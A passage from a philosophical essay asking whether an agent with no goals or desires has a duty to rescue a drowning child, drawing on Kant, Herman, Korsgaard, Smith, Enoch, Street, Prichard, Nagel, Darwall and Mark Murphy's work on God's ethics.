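3. Without such a result, only one feature of a law is left to guide the will, which is that a law holds for everyone.
4. So a dutiful agent acts only on principles that it could will everyone to act on.

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a *maxim*. Step 4 is his *universal law test*, which requires a person to act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. He says that to reach this test he has "robbed the will of every impulse". He sets impulses aside to find out what could guide people who do their duty, most of whom, unlike the goal-free agent, have many impulses.

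Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. "Nobody has to rescue strangers" is also a rule for everyone, so an agent that lived by it would be following a rule with the form of a law. Kant needs a further reason why the agent must be able to will that others follow the rule too. He later says that rational beings give themselves the moral law, which would explain why their own wills matter. But that is a new claim about rational beings, and it doesn't follow from setting their desires aside.

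The argument is also conditional. Kant says that lawfulness must guide the will if duty is not to be an "empty delusion", so he has shown at most what the agent's duty would be like if it had one. In the last part of the book he tries to remove the condition by arguing that a being that deliberates must think of itself as free, and that the moral law binds a free will. Many readers find this unconvincing, and Kant seems to have given it up by the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he treats our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no proof.

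### Running the test at the pond

In Kant's first example, a man in trouble wonders whether to make a promise he doesn't intend to keep. He should ask whether he could will that everyone in trouble do the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises and making them would be pointless, so the maxim would destroy itself. This test applies to any agent, whatever it wants, because the problem is in the maxim. But an agent without goals has no reason to get out of trouble, so it is unlikely to make the promise.

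Refusing to help is a harder case. Later in the book, Kant imagines a prosperous man who sees other people struggling and thinks it no concern of his. He takes nothing from them but won't help them. Kant admits that a world where everyone lived like this could exist. But he thinks the man can't will it, because he may one day want help, and the law he willed would deprive him of it.

Suppose the agent at the pond acts on the maxim "I will leave people in danger when I have no wish to help them". A passer-by can't will this as a universal law, since she would want someone to pull her out if she fell in. The agent wouldn't want to be rescued, so it can will that everyone ignore everyone else without contradicting anything else it wills. The test therefore seems to forbid the passer-by from walking away, but not the agent.

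The Kant scholar Barbara Herman considers a similar problem in *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984). A Stoic might say he would rather go without than depend on other people. Herman answers that he can't give up everything he might need help with, because he needs some things to continue setting ends at all, and a rational agent can't be indifferent to those. This is a good answer to the Stoic because he has projects. The agent in the well will also lose the ability to set ends if it starves, but this conflicts with its will only if it wills to remain an agent, which would be a goal.

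The test does constrain the agent in one case. Suppose it has already decided to save the child, and its foot sticks in the mud. It now wants somebody to throw it a rope, because otherwise she will drown, and it can't consistently will a world where nobody would. But by then it already has the goal that the test was supposed to make it adopt.

The agent may also have no maxim to test. The prosperous man has thought about other people's troubles and decided to ignore them, whereas the agent may simply be standing on the bank. To get it to act, Kant has to show that reason requires it to have a goal as well as to give up bad principles.

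### Ends that are also duties

Kant tries to show this in a later work, *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797). He defines an *end* as an object that a person acts to bring about, which makes it close to a goal. He points out that other people can force me to do things that serve their ends, but can't force me to make those ends my own. A father can make his son practise the piano every evening, but only the boy can make himself aim to play well. Kant concludes that if we have a duty to adopt some end, we must constrain ourselves to adopt it.

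His argument that there are such ends is short:

1. Every free action has an end.
2. If all our ends came from our inclinations, every requirement on our actions would be hypothetical.
3. But there is a categorical imperative.
4. So reason itself must require us to adopt at least one end.

This would suit the agent at the pond. It has no inclinations to supply its first goal, so reason would supply one. But anyone who doubts that the agent has duties will doubt premise 3, at least for this agent. Kant has explained what reason must be able to do if there are categorical imperatives, but this doesn't show that there are any.

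Kant thinks we have a duty to adopt two ends, our own perfection and the happiness of others. He leaves out our own happiness because we all want it anyway, and he thinks a duty constrains us to adopt an end we are reluctant to adopt. The goal-free agent doesn't want to be happy, so Kant would need a different reason to avoid the odd conclusion that it has a duty to make itself happy.

In *Obligatory Ends*, Herman tries to explain why having a will should bring these ends with it. She starts with a teacher who has the power to grade essays by merit. That power also lets the teacher give an A to a student who bribes her, but doing so is a misuse of it, and the A is worth having only because grades are meant to reflect merit. So the standard is part of the power, and the teacher is subject to it even when she ignores it. Herman thinks the will is like this. To have a will is to be able to act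 for reasons, and reasons have to meet a standard of correctness. Since we can't give up having a will the way a teacher can resign, one of our ends whenever we act for a purpose is to will correctly.

This reverses claim (2). For Herman, wanting something doesn't by itself give me a reason to get it. It must also be worth pursuing by a standard that doesn't come from my wanting it. She doesn't think this makes life grim. We can have lunch with a friend just because we expect to enjoy it, but enjoyment is worth pursuing partly because a life without it tends to leave people unable to think clearly.

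If one of our ends is to will correctly, we have to look after our ability to reason, and this gives Herman the first of Kant's two ends. She has two arguments for the second end. One is that we depend on other people's reasoning to keep our own in good order, and we affect their reasoning mostly by affecting how happy they are. The other is that we become persons through our attachments to others. A child who grows up ruthless about other people's well-being may be unable to love, which damages her own agency.

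These arguments are plausible for human beings, but the goal-free agent may never have been an infant. If it never was, and it can reason well by itself, neither argument gives it a reason to care whether anyone else is happy. Kant wanted a basis for duty that holds for every rational being, and by that standard Herman relies too much on human psychology.

She also says that the standard applies whenever we act purposively, and the agent on the bank is not acting. A referee who stays home on a free Saturday breaks none of the rules of refereeing. He would be failing only if he ought to have been at a match, and that "ought" would have to come from something other than those rules.

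Herman doesn't think obligatory ends cover emergencies, which she says fall directly under moral requirements on action. So the duty to rescue the child would have to come from something like the universal law test. She describes that test, roughly, as ruling out a maxim that can succeed only if other people don't act on it too. False promises fail the test, but standing on the bank instead of rescuing the child passes, because a person can still do it if everyone else does.

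### The holy will

Kant might have doubted that "duty" was the right word for an agent like this. In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from the *Groundwork*, he describes a perfectly good will, such as God's. It is subject to the same moral laws as ours, but we can't think of those laws as obliging it, because it already wills what they require. He concludes that "ought is here out of place". Similarly, we don't tell a mother that she ought to love her daughter when she plainly couldn't do otherwise.

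For Kant, the idea of duty includes the idea of constraint. Human beings feel this constraint because pleasure tempts them to break the moral law even while they recognise its authority. Virtue is the strength to resist that temptation, so beings that nothing could tempt would not need virtue.

The agent at the pond shares only one of a holy will's two features. Nothing pulls it away from the law, since it isn't worried about its shoes and has nowhere else to be. But a holy will is also certain to do what the law requires. The agent might not wade in, because the absence of resistance isn't enough to make it act.

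Kant makes a related point with numbers. Virtue is +*a*, vice is −*a*, and the mere lack of virtue, which he calls moral weakness, is 0. A man who holds the child under the water is at −*a*. The agent that stands on the bank looks like a 0, though "weakness" hardly fits, because it had no temptation to resist. Kant's scale allows for a failure that doesn't come from wanting the wrong thing, but his explanations of why people fail nearly all involve inclination.

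On the definition adopted at the start, a duty is an act that it would be wrong to omit without an excuse. This requires only that the agent could omit the act, and the goal-free agent could. If a duty had to be done against resistance, neither the agent nor God would have any. Kant uses the word in this narrower sense, but he still thinks the moral law applies to a holy will. So even if nothing tempts the agent to leave the child in the water, it may still do wrong by leaving it there, and "ought" is appropriate when there is a real chance that the agent won't rescue the child.

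### Korsgaard and practical identity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to reach Kant's conclusion by starting from what people already value. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she observes that human beings can step back from their desires. A dog that wants a sausage goes after it, but a woman who wants to read her brother's diary can ask herself whether wanting to is a good enough reason. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can act. Korsgaard thinks the answer depends on who she takes herself to be. If she thinks of herself as a loyal sister, she will leave the diary alone. Korsgaard calls such a self-conception a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living.

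The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. A reflective agent can act only on desires that it endorses.
2. It endorses them in the light of some practical identity that it values.
3. It can give up any particular identity, but it needs to have one, because it is a reflective being that can't act without reasons.
4. So in valuing any identity, it treats its own nature as a reflective being, which Korsgaard calls its humanity, as something that matters.
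5. Reasons are public, so it must treat other people's humanity as mattering too.

Step 5 is the one that would help the child. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which can't be entirely private. If I am tormenting a stranger and he asks how I would like it if someone did that to me, I realise that I would dislike it and would also think that person had a reason to stop. I then have to admit that I have a reason to stop too.

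Step 2 is a problem for the agent at the pond because it assumes that the agent already values itself under some description. This agent has no family role, no profession, and no desires to step back from. Korsgaard concludes that if you value anything at all, you must value humanity, and she accepts that a reflective being with no practical identity would have no reasons and could not act. People do act, so they always meet the condition of valuing something.

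A defender could reply that the agent does value something once it takes the child's danger as a reason and wades in. Perhaps that commits it to valuing its own humanity and everyone else's. But an agent that stays on the bank hasn't committed itself to anything, so the argument gives the agent a reason to rescue her only after it has already found one for itself.

Step 4 is also doubtful. I need glasses because I am short-sighted, but I can value my glasses without valuing being short-sighted. Likewise, a person might need reasons because she is reflective, and value the life those reasons give her, but still think of reflection as a nuisance.

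### Smith and the good agent

Michael Smith relies less on what people value and more on what agents do. Once we know what a toaster is, we know roughly what makes one toaster better than another, and the same is true of burglars and tennis players. Smith thinks it is also true of agents. An agent tries to find out what the world is like and to get what it wants, so a good agent does both well.

Smith sets out the argument most clearly in a lecture, *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* He says that an ideal agent would be able to learn what the world is like, whatever it is like, and to realise its desires, whatever they are. But suppose it wants to believe that grass is red. It can satisfy this desire or know the colour of grass, but not both. The conflict goes away if it has a stronger desire not to interfere with its own ability to learn the truth. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must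 have this stronger desire, because otherwise it would be ideal only if its other desires happened not to conflict with learning the truth.

The same problem arises over time. What I want today could ruin my chances of getting what I want next year, or leave me unable to think. An ideal agent would therefore want not to interfere with its later self, and to help that self keep its abilities. Smith then argues that other people are in much the same position toward me as my present self is toward my later self, since they too can interfere with me or fail to help me. So my abilities are secure only if the people around me have the same two desires about everyone. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that all of them want to help and not to interfere.

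On Smith's theory, we have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do. So every agent, whatever it wants, has a reason to help others keep their abilities and a reason not to interfere with them. Drowning would end all of the child's abilities, so the agent has a reason to pull her out.

Smith first defended morality differently, arguing in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that perfectly rational agents would all come to want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls that attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who think as carefully as they can and take account of each other's arguments. One ends up with utilitarian desires and the other with desires that fit a theory based on what people could agree to. To say which of them had reasoned ideally, we would already have to know what is desirable, but the agreement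 of ideal reasoners was supposed to settle that.

Smith's new argument compares two pictures of an ideal agent. On the first, which he calls Humean, an ideal agent has coherent desires, knows how to satisfy them and can control itself. But acting on its desires at 30 may prevent it from satisfying its desires at 60, and other people may want to stop it, so whether it does what it has reason to do depends partly on luck. On the second picture, an agent is open to criticism simply for lacking the desires to help others and not interfere with them. People who lack those desires can recognise the fault and use their self-control to make up for it. He thinks agents do what they have reason to do more reliably on the second picture, and that it assumes nothing more mysterious than the first. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is the best possible picture, and he leaves vague what the reasons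 to help and not to interfere require and how much each weighs.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from one's later self to other people. My abilities are safer if my neighbours want to help me, but not necessarily if I want to help them. A selfish man living among saints would be as secure as a saint living there. Smith has argued elsewhere that treating my reliance on other people differently from my reliance on myself would be arbitrary, since the people I rely on have the same interest in being left alone as I have. He may be right, but then the argument depends heavily on a ban on arbitrary distinctions, and something can be good of its kind, as a toaster can, without regard for others of that kind.

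It is also unclear whether the agent at the pond is an agent in Smith's sense. In 2024 he defines agents as beings whose behaviour we can explain by their intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, and their beliefs about how to satisfy them. Magpies, sharks and perhaps some insects qualify. But he says only agents that can understand reasoned criticism have normative reasons, so a shark has none. Unlike the shark, the goal-free agent understands what it would be to deserve criticism, but it has no intrinsic desires. If the definition requires actual desires, Smith's argument does not apply to it. In the earlier lecture, however, Smith defines a rational agent as someone with the *capacity* to realise its desires. The goal-free agent may have that capacity, just as a violinist without a violin still has the ability to play. If it does, its ideal counterpart would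 want the child to live, and the agent has a reason to save her.

Even then, we need to know whether it is only a reason or also a duty. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, grants the versions of Smith's theory published up to 2015 and argues that they support a stricter duty not to interfere than to help. Anyone can avoid interfering with others by doing nothing. But there are always more people to help, and someone who tried to help them all would have no time for her other aims and would find those aims in constant conflict. An ideal agent is supposed to avoid that sort of disorder. Davis concludes that non-interference is always required and helping only sometimes.

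The agent can fulfil the duty that always holds by standing still, without helping the child. But Davis suggests that helping may be required when it doesn't conflict with any of the agent's other dominant desires, the ones an ideal agent would always put first. The agent at the pond has no career or children to attend to, so if nobody else needs its help, it lacks the usual excuse for not helping the child. If Smith's theory applies to the goal-free agent at all, it may therefore require more help from that agent than from the rest of us.

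### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch objects to all theories of this kind. He imagines someone who accepts the constitutivist's claim that nobody counts as an agent without certain aims, but who is happy not to be an agent. This person will be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks those aims, and will perform shmactions instead of actions. Enoch asks why he should care about being an agent instead.

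Enoch compares agency with chess. Trying to checkmate your opponent is part of playing chess, but that gives you a reason to attack the king only if you have a reason to play. A grandfather who slides the pieces about to amuse a two-year-old isn't playing chess, so he isn't playing it badly. Smith's own examples suggest the same worry. He says that a parasite is better the more successfully it feeds off its host, but nobody thinks that a tapeworm that can't feed has done anything wrong.

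Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can opt out of agency as they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero develops this reply in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009). I can think about whether to play chess without playing it, but if I think about whether to be an agent, I am already weighing reasons and trying to decide, which is what agents do. So a shmagent who asks why he should be an agent is already one.

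Enoch answers that being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to do it well. If I couldn't stop playing chess, I might still not care whether I won, and I could sensibly ask why I should. He also thinks a sceptic can use constitutivism's own standards to argue against it without accepting them, just as an atheist can point out a contradiction in a creed.

The agent at the pond hasn't asked the question, whoever is right about people who do. Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), says that human beings are condemned to choose and act, and that even someone who resolutely stands still to avoid this has chosen to stand still, and so has acted. This is true of a man who refuses to get out of bed, but the goal-free agent isn't refusing anything. Until the thought of rescuing the child occurs to it, its standing there isn't a choice, so there is no choice for any standard to apply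 to.

Once the thought occurs to it, the agent may start to deliberate, and Ferrero's reply then has some force. An agent that is trying to work out what it ought to do can't ignore whether its beliefs are true or its conclusions consistent, or it would not be working anything out. But it could meet these standards, conclude that it has no reason to take either course, and stay where it was. To condemn that conclusion, a constitutivist has to add something, such as Smith's desire that everyone be helped or Korsgaard's respect for humanity. The agent could lack both and still deliberate, so they are not inescapable in the way that consistency is.

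### Starting from no values

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), the philosopher Sharon Street accepts part of constitutivism, namely that valuing something brings certain requirements with it. If a man says he values being fit, knows that he can get fit only by exercising, and feels no pull to exercise, then he doesn't really value being fit. But such requirements tell him only what follows from the values he has. Street holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from their own values, given the facts.

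Street accepts the consequences of this, even for a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to torture people and has no other value that conflicts with that desire. She thinks he is making no mistake and has reason to torture people, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

On Street's theory, an agent that values nothing has no reasons, so the agent at the pond has no reason either to save the child or to leave her there. Street thinks we can question any of our values by relying on others, but that if we set them all aside at once and ask what to value, no standard remains that could make an answer right or wrong. Williams also left an agent with an empty motivational set without reasons, but Street aims her explanation directly at Kant's hope of getting moral conclusions from practical reason alone.

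If the thought "I ought to save her" simply came to the agent and the agent accepted it, the agent would then value something, and Street could say that it had a reason to wade in. But if the thought had been "I ought to count the reeds", the agent would have had just as good a reason to count the reeds, so the rescue would not have been the correct response to anything.

A Kantian could point out that some conclusions need no premises. For example, we can know that it is either raining or not raining without looking out of the window. But because this is true whatever the weather, it doesn't tell us whether to bring in the washing. Similarly, the requirements that seem to come with agency alone, such as not contradicting oneself, apply to the agent at the pond as soon as it begins to reason, but it can meet them without saving the drowning child.

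Street seems right about this, so deriving the duty from agency alone looks unlikely to succeed. But she goes further and says that nothing can be a reason for an agent unless it follows from what that agent values. The agent can recognize that the child is in danger even though that fact isn't part of its values. Street's main argument that such facts don't give reasons by themselves is in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that evolution shaped what human beings value, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched truths that held independently of them. This is a reason to be less sure of our judgment that the child's danger calls for a rescue, but it doesn't show that the judgment is false.

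## Try to rest the duty on the people it protects

If a dinner guest is allergic to nuts, her host must not serve her the walnut cake. The reason is her allergy, and most of us would say it is reason enough even if the host dislikes her and has nothing to gain from her good health. Perhaps the duty at the pond works the same way. The child will drown unless someone pulls her out, and the agent can do it, so it must. The agent has to understand her danger and be able to help, but it doesn't have to want anything or value its own humanity.

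Most people who have never read any philosophy would probably give this explanation. It conflicts with claim (2), because it implies that the child's danger gives the agent a reason to act whatever the agent's goals are. It is hard to explain how a fact about one being can require something of another that doesn't care about it.

### Prichard on asking for a proof

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought nobody could explain this and nobody needed to. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he says that when people find a duty irksome, they wonder whether they really ought to do it and want moral philosophy to prove that they should. Philosophers have offered two kinds of proof. Some say that keeping our promises will make us happier, which might make us want to keep them but wouldn't show that we ought to. Others say that keeping promises is good or has good results.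 But this proves that we have a duty only if we ought to bring about what is good, and someone who doubts the first duty can doubt that one too.

Prichard concluded that we recognise a duty directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Thinking can help by supplying facts. For example, a man might not see that he shouldn't tell a certain story until he realises it will hurt a listener. Once he knows this, he needs no further premise. If he still has doubts, he should face the situation, or imagine it as fully as he can, instead of looking for an argument.

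If the agent at the pond asked why it should save the child, Prichard would tell it to look at her. This answer is partly right. Suppose a father asks why he should feed his baby, and is satisfied when someone tells him that the crying annoys the neighbours. He has a reason to feed the baby, but he has missed the one that matters, which is that the baby is hungry.

One objection is that Prichard asserts what he was asked to show. A man who thinks it is wrong to cut one's hair on a Friday could also say that he sees this directly. People who think our only duty is to do no harm can look at the same child and say they see no duty to rescue her.

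A defender of Prichard can fairly reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Hobbes's stops at people's wish to stay alive, and anyone who asks why that wish gives them a reason will get no better answer than the agent got. But the pond example has another problem. We usually imagine someone like ourselves beside the pond, so we mostly learn what people like us ought to do. Prichard himself argued in *Duty and Ignorance of Fact* (1932) that a duty can't be a property of an act, since a person may have a duty to do something that she never does. He held that the duty is a fact about the person, that she ought to do it. If he was right, we can't find out whether the agent has a duty by looking only at the child.

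### Nagel on pain

Thomas Nagel gives more of an argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines lying in a hospital burn ward after a fire. He and the man in the next bed both want something for the pain, and the man says he hopes they will both get morphine. If pain gave a reason only to the person who had it, this remark would be puzzling. We could see why the man wanted morphine for himself, but not why he wanted Nagel to have some, unless Nagel's groaning was bothering him.

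Nagel thinks there is no puzzle, because a person in agony thinks the agony is bad and ought to stop, and it matters little whose agony it is. He calls the reason to relieve pain *agent-neutral*, meaning it is a reason for anyone. A reason is *agent-relative* if it essentially refers to the person who has it, like a woman's reason to go to her own daughter's wedding.

If Nagel is right, the child's terror as she swallows water is a reason for the agent at the pond to pull her out. The agent can have this reason without any particular desire, as long as it is able to view the world objectively and give its own position no special weight. It might find this easier than we do, since it has no interests of its own to set aside.

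Critics like Mackie think that reasons of this kind would be very strange. Nagel answers that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious extra ingredient of pain. But Mackie could reply that a reason that holds for a being with no desires is as strange as that ingredient would be, so Nagel still has to convince us that there is such a reason.

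The burn ward doesn't quite show that someone who cared about nobody would be making a mistake. We could explain everything the patients think about their own pain by saying that it is bad for them, and the man's kindness by saying that he cares about Nagel. The man's hope does show that people take each other's pain as a reason.

Nagel also starts from what it is like to be in pain, which the agent may never have felt. This is less of a problem, because a woman born unable to feel pain can learn from other people that burns hurt and see why she should keep a toddler away from the stove.

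### Darwall on demands

The child's suffering might give the agent a very good reason to help without giving it a duty to help. Stephen Darwall illustrates the difference in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with the example of someone standing on your foot. You might persuade him that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it, which would give him the same kind of reason to move that a bystander would have to push him off. Or you might tell him to get off, as someone with the authority to demand it. Darwall calls the reason given by such a demand a *second-personal reason*, because it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. On his view, we have a duty to do whatever other members of the moral community have the authority to demand of us, and they can hold us accountable if we don't.

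If the child's head is under the water, she can't demand anything. Darwall allows other people to make demands on behalf of those who can't, so a man on the far bank could demand help for her.

Hart's gunman also makes a demand, but he has no authority to make it. Darwall, following the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, adds that people can be under an obligation only if they can accept the demand as legitimate and hold themselves to it. This account suits an agent that no threat could influence. A dog can't meet the condition, but the agent at the pond can understand the man's shout, judge whether he is entitled to demand a rescue, and act on that judgment. It is less clear whether the agent could also blame itself for ignoring him.

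However, authority usually depends on a shared practice. A sergeant can order a private to do twenty press-ups because they both belong to the army. If he gives the same order to a tourist outside the barracks, the tourist doesn't have to obey. The agent might be in the tourist's position, since it has never joined any shared practice.

Darwall replies that everyone who makes demands is already committed to a shared authority. A man who complains that you are standing on his foot assumes you can see that his complaint is fair, so he has to accept that you could fairly make the same complaint to him. Nearly all of us complain about something, but the agent doesn't, because it doesn't mind if someone stands on its foot. It has therefore never made a demand that would commit it to accepting the child's. Korsgaard's argument had a similar difficulty.

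Darwall could still be right about what a duty is. But if the child has authority over an agent that has never claimed any for itself, something about her must explain that authority, and the natural explanation is her worth as a person.

### A perfect being that needs nothing

Philosophers of religion have asked what the worth of ordinary people would mean to an agent with no needs. Mark Murphy's *God's Own Ethics* (2017) examines what reasons an absolutely perfect being would have for looking after its creatures. Such a being does have goals, since it can decide to create a world and act for its creatures' sake. But nobody can harm it, and it has nothing to gain by being kind.

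Murphy borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. If an agent has a *requiring reason* to act, not acting is a failing unless something outweighs that reason. A *justifying reason* makes an act sensible, but an agent needs no reason to ignore it. If a woman on a beach sees a jellyfish next to her foot, she has a requiring reason to move the foot. The warmth of the sea gives her a justifying reason to swim, but she can stay on her towel without having a reason to. Murphy thinks that the welfare of creatures gives God a justifying reason, so it makes sense for God to help them, but God needs no reason to leave them alone.

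He begins by asking why anyone should look after other people. Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, says that reasons of this kind call for an explanation, and that each of the main explanations relies on something that human beings have and God lacks:

- Followers of Hobbes say that we are vulnerable and depend on each other.
- Followers of Hume rely on psychological dispositions, such as sympathy, that don't come from our being rational.
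- Followers of Aristotle say that what counts as acting well depends on the kind of creature one is.
- The more plausible followers of Kant say that each of us is only one person among others, so it would be arbitrary to value ourselves and not them.

Murphy also accepts a strong version of claim (1), that an act is morally required only if there are decisive reasons to do it. So if God has no requiring reasons to help, God has no duty to help.

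Prichard would have refused to give any such explanation. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, Murphy points out that a reason relates three things: a fact, an act and an agent. Rain is a reason for a cat to come indoors, but not for a duck. Murphy thinks we shouldn't be surprised if agents who differ greatly have different reasons. He is impatient with theorists who simply announce that morality binds every rational being, because they take for granted what is in dispute.

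This gives us reason to doubt that God has to help, but Murphy also wants to show that God doesn't have to. He argues that a perfect being would be as sovereign as possible, and that more discretion over the world makes it more sovereign. A requirement to promote creatures' welfare would reduce that discretion. Duncan (2018), in a review of *God's Own Ethics*, explains that Murphy's method therefore favours the most permissive reasonable account of God's duties.

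Murphy does set one limit, which is that God never intends evil, either as an end or as a means. Whatever someone intends becomes part of what counts as success for them. If a man poisons his aunt to inherit her house, his plan fails unless she dies. Murphy thinks it would be unfitting for a perfect being's success to depend on something bad. God can still foresee an evil and make use of it, just as a man who buys life insurance makes use of the fact that he will die, though he doesn't intend to die. God's reason not to intend a creature's suffering therefore comes from God's own goodness rather than from the creature's welfare.

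### Is indifference a failing?

Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, rejects the idea that God's obligations have little in common with ours. He argues, roughly, that an all-knowing being would know which acts were morally best, and that knowing an act is good gives anyone some motivation to do it. Other inclinations often stop humans from acting on that motivation, but an all-powerful being has no such inclinations, so it would always do what is best.

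Part of this applies to the goal-free agent, which has no competing inclinations either. If it knew that it ought to save the child, and this knowledge motivated it even slightly, it would have no motive to do otherwise. But Murphy replies that Swinburne's argument works only if there is already some truth about what God morally ought to do, and he thinks there isn't. One could make the same reply about the agent at the pond. Swinburne's argument gives us reason to expect that the agent would fulfill any duty it knew about, but no reason to think that it has one.

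Swinburne also argues that the more an outcome depends on someone, the more responsible they are for it. A doctor on whom a patient's life almost entirely depends has a greater obligation not to make a mistake than one whose mistakes probably won't matter. On this view, God must owe us even more than parents owe their children, because he is the full cause of our existence and parents are only a very small part of the cause of their children's. The agent at the pond didn't create the child, but it is in much the same position as the doctor, because nobody else can save her. Murphy answers that different, more exalted norms might apply to God. That answer is less plausible for the agent, because it isn't exalted.

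In *The Divine Ethic and the Argument from Evil*, Jordan gives an example close to the pond case. A forest fire is approaching a deer trapped behind a high fence. Jones sees this on a surveillance camera and could open a gate by flipping a switch, without any disadvantage to herself or anyone else. Jordan stipulates that she has no moral duty to help deer and no moral reason that requires her to. She leaves the gate closed for no reason. He thinks we would conclude that she lacks something important, which is mercy.

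He then argues that even if God has no moral duties, perfect rationality would require him to prevent pointless suffering. A perfectly rational being wouldn't knowingly bring about a worse state of affairs when it could just as easily bring about a better one. Murphy replies that this assumes every rational agent must prefer a world with less suffering, which is the point in dispute. Suffering is bad because of what it does to those who suffer, so an agent has reason to care about suffering only if the agent has reason to care about those who suffer. Murphy adds that every human being should care about every other human being's suffering, and that his view of God doesn't change this.

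Murphy is right that Jordan can't settle the matter by building concern for others into the definition of rationality. But Nagel denies Murphy's claim about suffering, and Jones's case is some evidence for Nagel's view. Jordan's stipulation is hard to believe. If we think worse of Jones for leaving the gate shut, we probably think the deer's suffering was a reason she should have acted on.

Duncan imagines that only he can press a button that would rid the world of malaria without harmful side effects, and that he declines, saying he has no wish to concern himself with malaria. He thinks this answer would show that he was oblivious to a strong reason to press the button. He also complains that Murphy never gives an everyday example of a purely justifying reason. On the more usual view, reasons differ only in strength, and rationality requires us to do what the strongest ones favour. An agent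 without goals would then have to press the button if the suffering gave it any reason to, because it would have no reason not to.

A justifying reason might still be enough to move the agent to rescue the child. Wilson, in *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil*, considers a God who is perfectly free and so has no brute desires, meaning desires that don't come from recognising a reason. Only reasons can motivate such a being, presumably in proportion to their strength. If there is something good about helping creatures, God will therefore be inclined to help them, even if he wouldn't be irrational not to. Climenhaga (2020), in a review of *God's Own Ethics*, similarly suggests that justifying reasons may incline an agent to act without requiring it to. The goal-free agent has no brute desires either, but it may not be perfectly rational, so it may not respond to its reasons as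 reliably as Wilson's God does. Even if it did respond, that would show only that it was likely to rescue the child, not that it would be wrong not to.

### The worth of persons

Cuneo and Strabbing (2023), in *Wholly Good, Holy God*, object that when Murphy repeats his survey of moral theories in his later book, *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021), he leaves out the most promising explanation. They suggest that human beings have great worth, partly because of the capacities that make them persons, and that this worth gives them rights to certain kinds of treatment. A perfectly rational being responds fittingly to its reasons, so God would have strong reasons to treat people accordingly. This explanation doesn't require God to be vulnerable, sympathetic or human.

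The agent at the pond needs this kind of explanation because it relies only on what the child is. Murphy had considered something like it, and calls it his opponents' best hope. His first reply is that the view is contentious and nobody should take it for granted. His second concerns God in particular. God is the source of all the goodness in creatures, and Murphy finds it very implausible that their goodness should place requirements on its source. As Climenhaga explains, Murphy thinks that only God has intrinsic value and that everything else has value by sharing in God's. On this view, if more creatures flourish, there are more good things but not more goodness.

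Cuneo and Strabbing agree that a person's worth may be a way of resembling God, and Murphy could say that God, as the source of the resemblance, isn't answerable to it. In the same way, a novelist may burn her own manuscript, though a visitor who burned it would wrong her. But people aren't manuscripts, and a mother can't justify leaving her daughter to drown by saying that she made her. Miller (2020), in a review of *God's Own Ethics*, wonders whether God would have requiring reasons to look after us if he were our parent as well as our creator.

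However that turns out, the agent at the pond is in the visitor's position. The child's worth doesn't come from the agent, just as the visitor didn't write the manuscript.

### What depends on perfection

Murphy concludes that even a perfect being doesn't have to help. This may not count against the duty of an agent with no goals to help at the pond, because some of his premises depend on God's being perfect, and others only on God's having no needs or human desires.

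| What Murphy says about God | What it depends on | Does it apply to the goal-free agent? |
|---|---|---|
| He isn't vulnerable or dependent | Having no needs | Yes, in effect, because it doesn't mind being hurt |
| He has no human sympathies | Having no such desires | Yes |
| He isn't human | His nature | Only if the agent isn't human either |
| He isn't just one person among others | Perfection | No |
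| He is the source of all goodness | Perfection | No |
| A requirement to help would limit his sovereignty | Perfection | No |
| Intending evil would be unfitting for him | Perfection | Not as it stands |

Unlike God, the agent is one among others, so it isn't exempt from the Kantian argument for the reason God is. But that argument starts from how each of us has to value ourselves, and concludes that we should extend the same concern to other people. The agent may not value itself at all. If so, it has no such concern to extend, and the argument fails for it too.

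Murphy's main reason for denying that the worth of persons binds God is that God is its source, and his argument from sovereignty supports the same conclusion. Neither argument applies to an agent that created nothing and rules nobody. Only his warning that the view is contentious carries over. So God might be free to leave a child in the water while the agent wasn't. This removes Murphy's best reasons for doubting that the child's worth binds the agent, though it doesn't prove that it does.

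### Not harming and helping

On Murphy's account, God must never intend a creature's suffering, but only because doing so would be unfitting for a perfect, holy being. The agent is neither perfect nor holy, so if creatures' welfare gave it only justifying reasons, Murphy's argument wouldn't rule out its pushing the child in, and a duty not to harm her needs some other ground.

Murphy's limit is also narrower than a duty not to harm. Wilson discusses an example by Erik Wielenberg in which God puts on a beautiful display of lights and a symphony by creating a few people whose lives are short and agonising. God doesn't intend their agony, and Murphy accepts that a perfect being might be able to do this, though he says it wouldn't deserve the sufferers' allegiance. Suppose the agent is carrying a ladder past the pond and can see that if it turns round, the ladder will knock the child into the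 water. It doesn't intend to hurt her, but most of us would say that it must not turn round. Murphy would agree if the agent were human, because he thinks we have requiring reasons not to step on someone's toes on the way to the coffee when another route is just as easy.

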